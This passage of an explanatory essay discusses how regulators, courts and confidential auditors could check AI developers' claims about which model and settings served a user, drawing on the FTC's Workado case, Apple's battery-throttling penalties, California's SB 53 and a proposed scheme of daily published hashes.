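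There seems to be no public case of a regulator or court penalising an AI developer for secretly changing the model behind a name. But the FTC has acted on other false claims about AI. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when a test had found it to be 53% accurate.

Apple's treatment of old iPhones is a closer comparison. In December 2017, after users published speed measurements, Apple admitted that its updates slowed phones with worn batteries. It did this for a sensible reason, to stop the phones from shutting down unexpectedly. In 2020 France still fined it €25 million for not telling customers, and Apple agreed to pay $113 million to settle claims by more than 30 US states. So a good reason for a change may not excuse a company for failing to disclose it. But a chatbot's users cannot inspect the server the way iPhone owners could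 measure their own phones.

A lawsuit could help outsiders check a developer's statement, because a court can order the company to hand over internal records and can keep those records confidential. But some companies' terms require private arbitration, where the records and the outcome may stay secret.

### Inspection without publication

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A precise account of a safeguard can help people get around it, and a list of the signs that trigger OpenAI's account checks would help people who share or steal accounts avoid them. Information about servers can help thieves find a model's weights, and routing rules and training methods can help competitors. According to the law firm Steptoe, SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and sensitive information from their reports.

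These reasons justify hiding how a safeguard works more than hiding which model answered. The hard case is a filter that is easier to defeat if users can see when it has been triggered. For such a filter, the developer could publish the general rule and show the details to an auditor who has promised to keep them confidential.

A sealed record would make the auditor's work more reliable. Each day the developer would combine its routing rules, prompts, settings and model fingerprints into one file, add a long random number, and publish the file's hash. The random number would prevent anyone from working out the contents by guessing. If customers later complained about 10 July, the auditor could ask for that day's file and check its hash against the published one. A match would show that the developer had not rewritten the file after the complaint. The file could still have been false from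 the start, so the auditor would also regenerate some of that day's answers to check it.

The customer would give the auditor the number of the disputed session. The auditor would report whether the named model had answered with the registered settings, without describing the safeguards. In the dispute over Claude and machine learning, this check could have tested Anthropic's statement that it does not weaken answers at serving time. Checking its statement about how it trained Claude would require a separate inspection of the training records.

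The auditor should also report on a fixed timetable, whether or not anyone has complained. A missing report would suggest guilt if the auditor published only good news, and reporting only after accusations would draw attention to rumours. British agencies aim for the same consistency when they neither confirm nor deny claims, but the auditor would give an answer.

SB 1047, the failed California bill that preceded SB 53, would have required annual third-party audits. SB 53 left them out, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so this kind of inspection would be voluntary for a developer in California.
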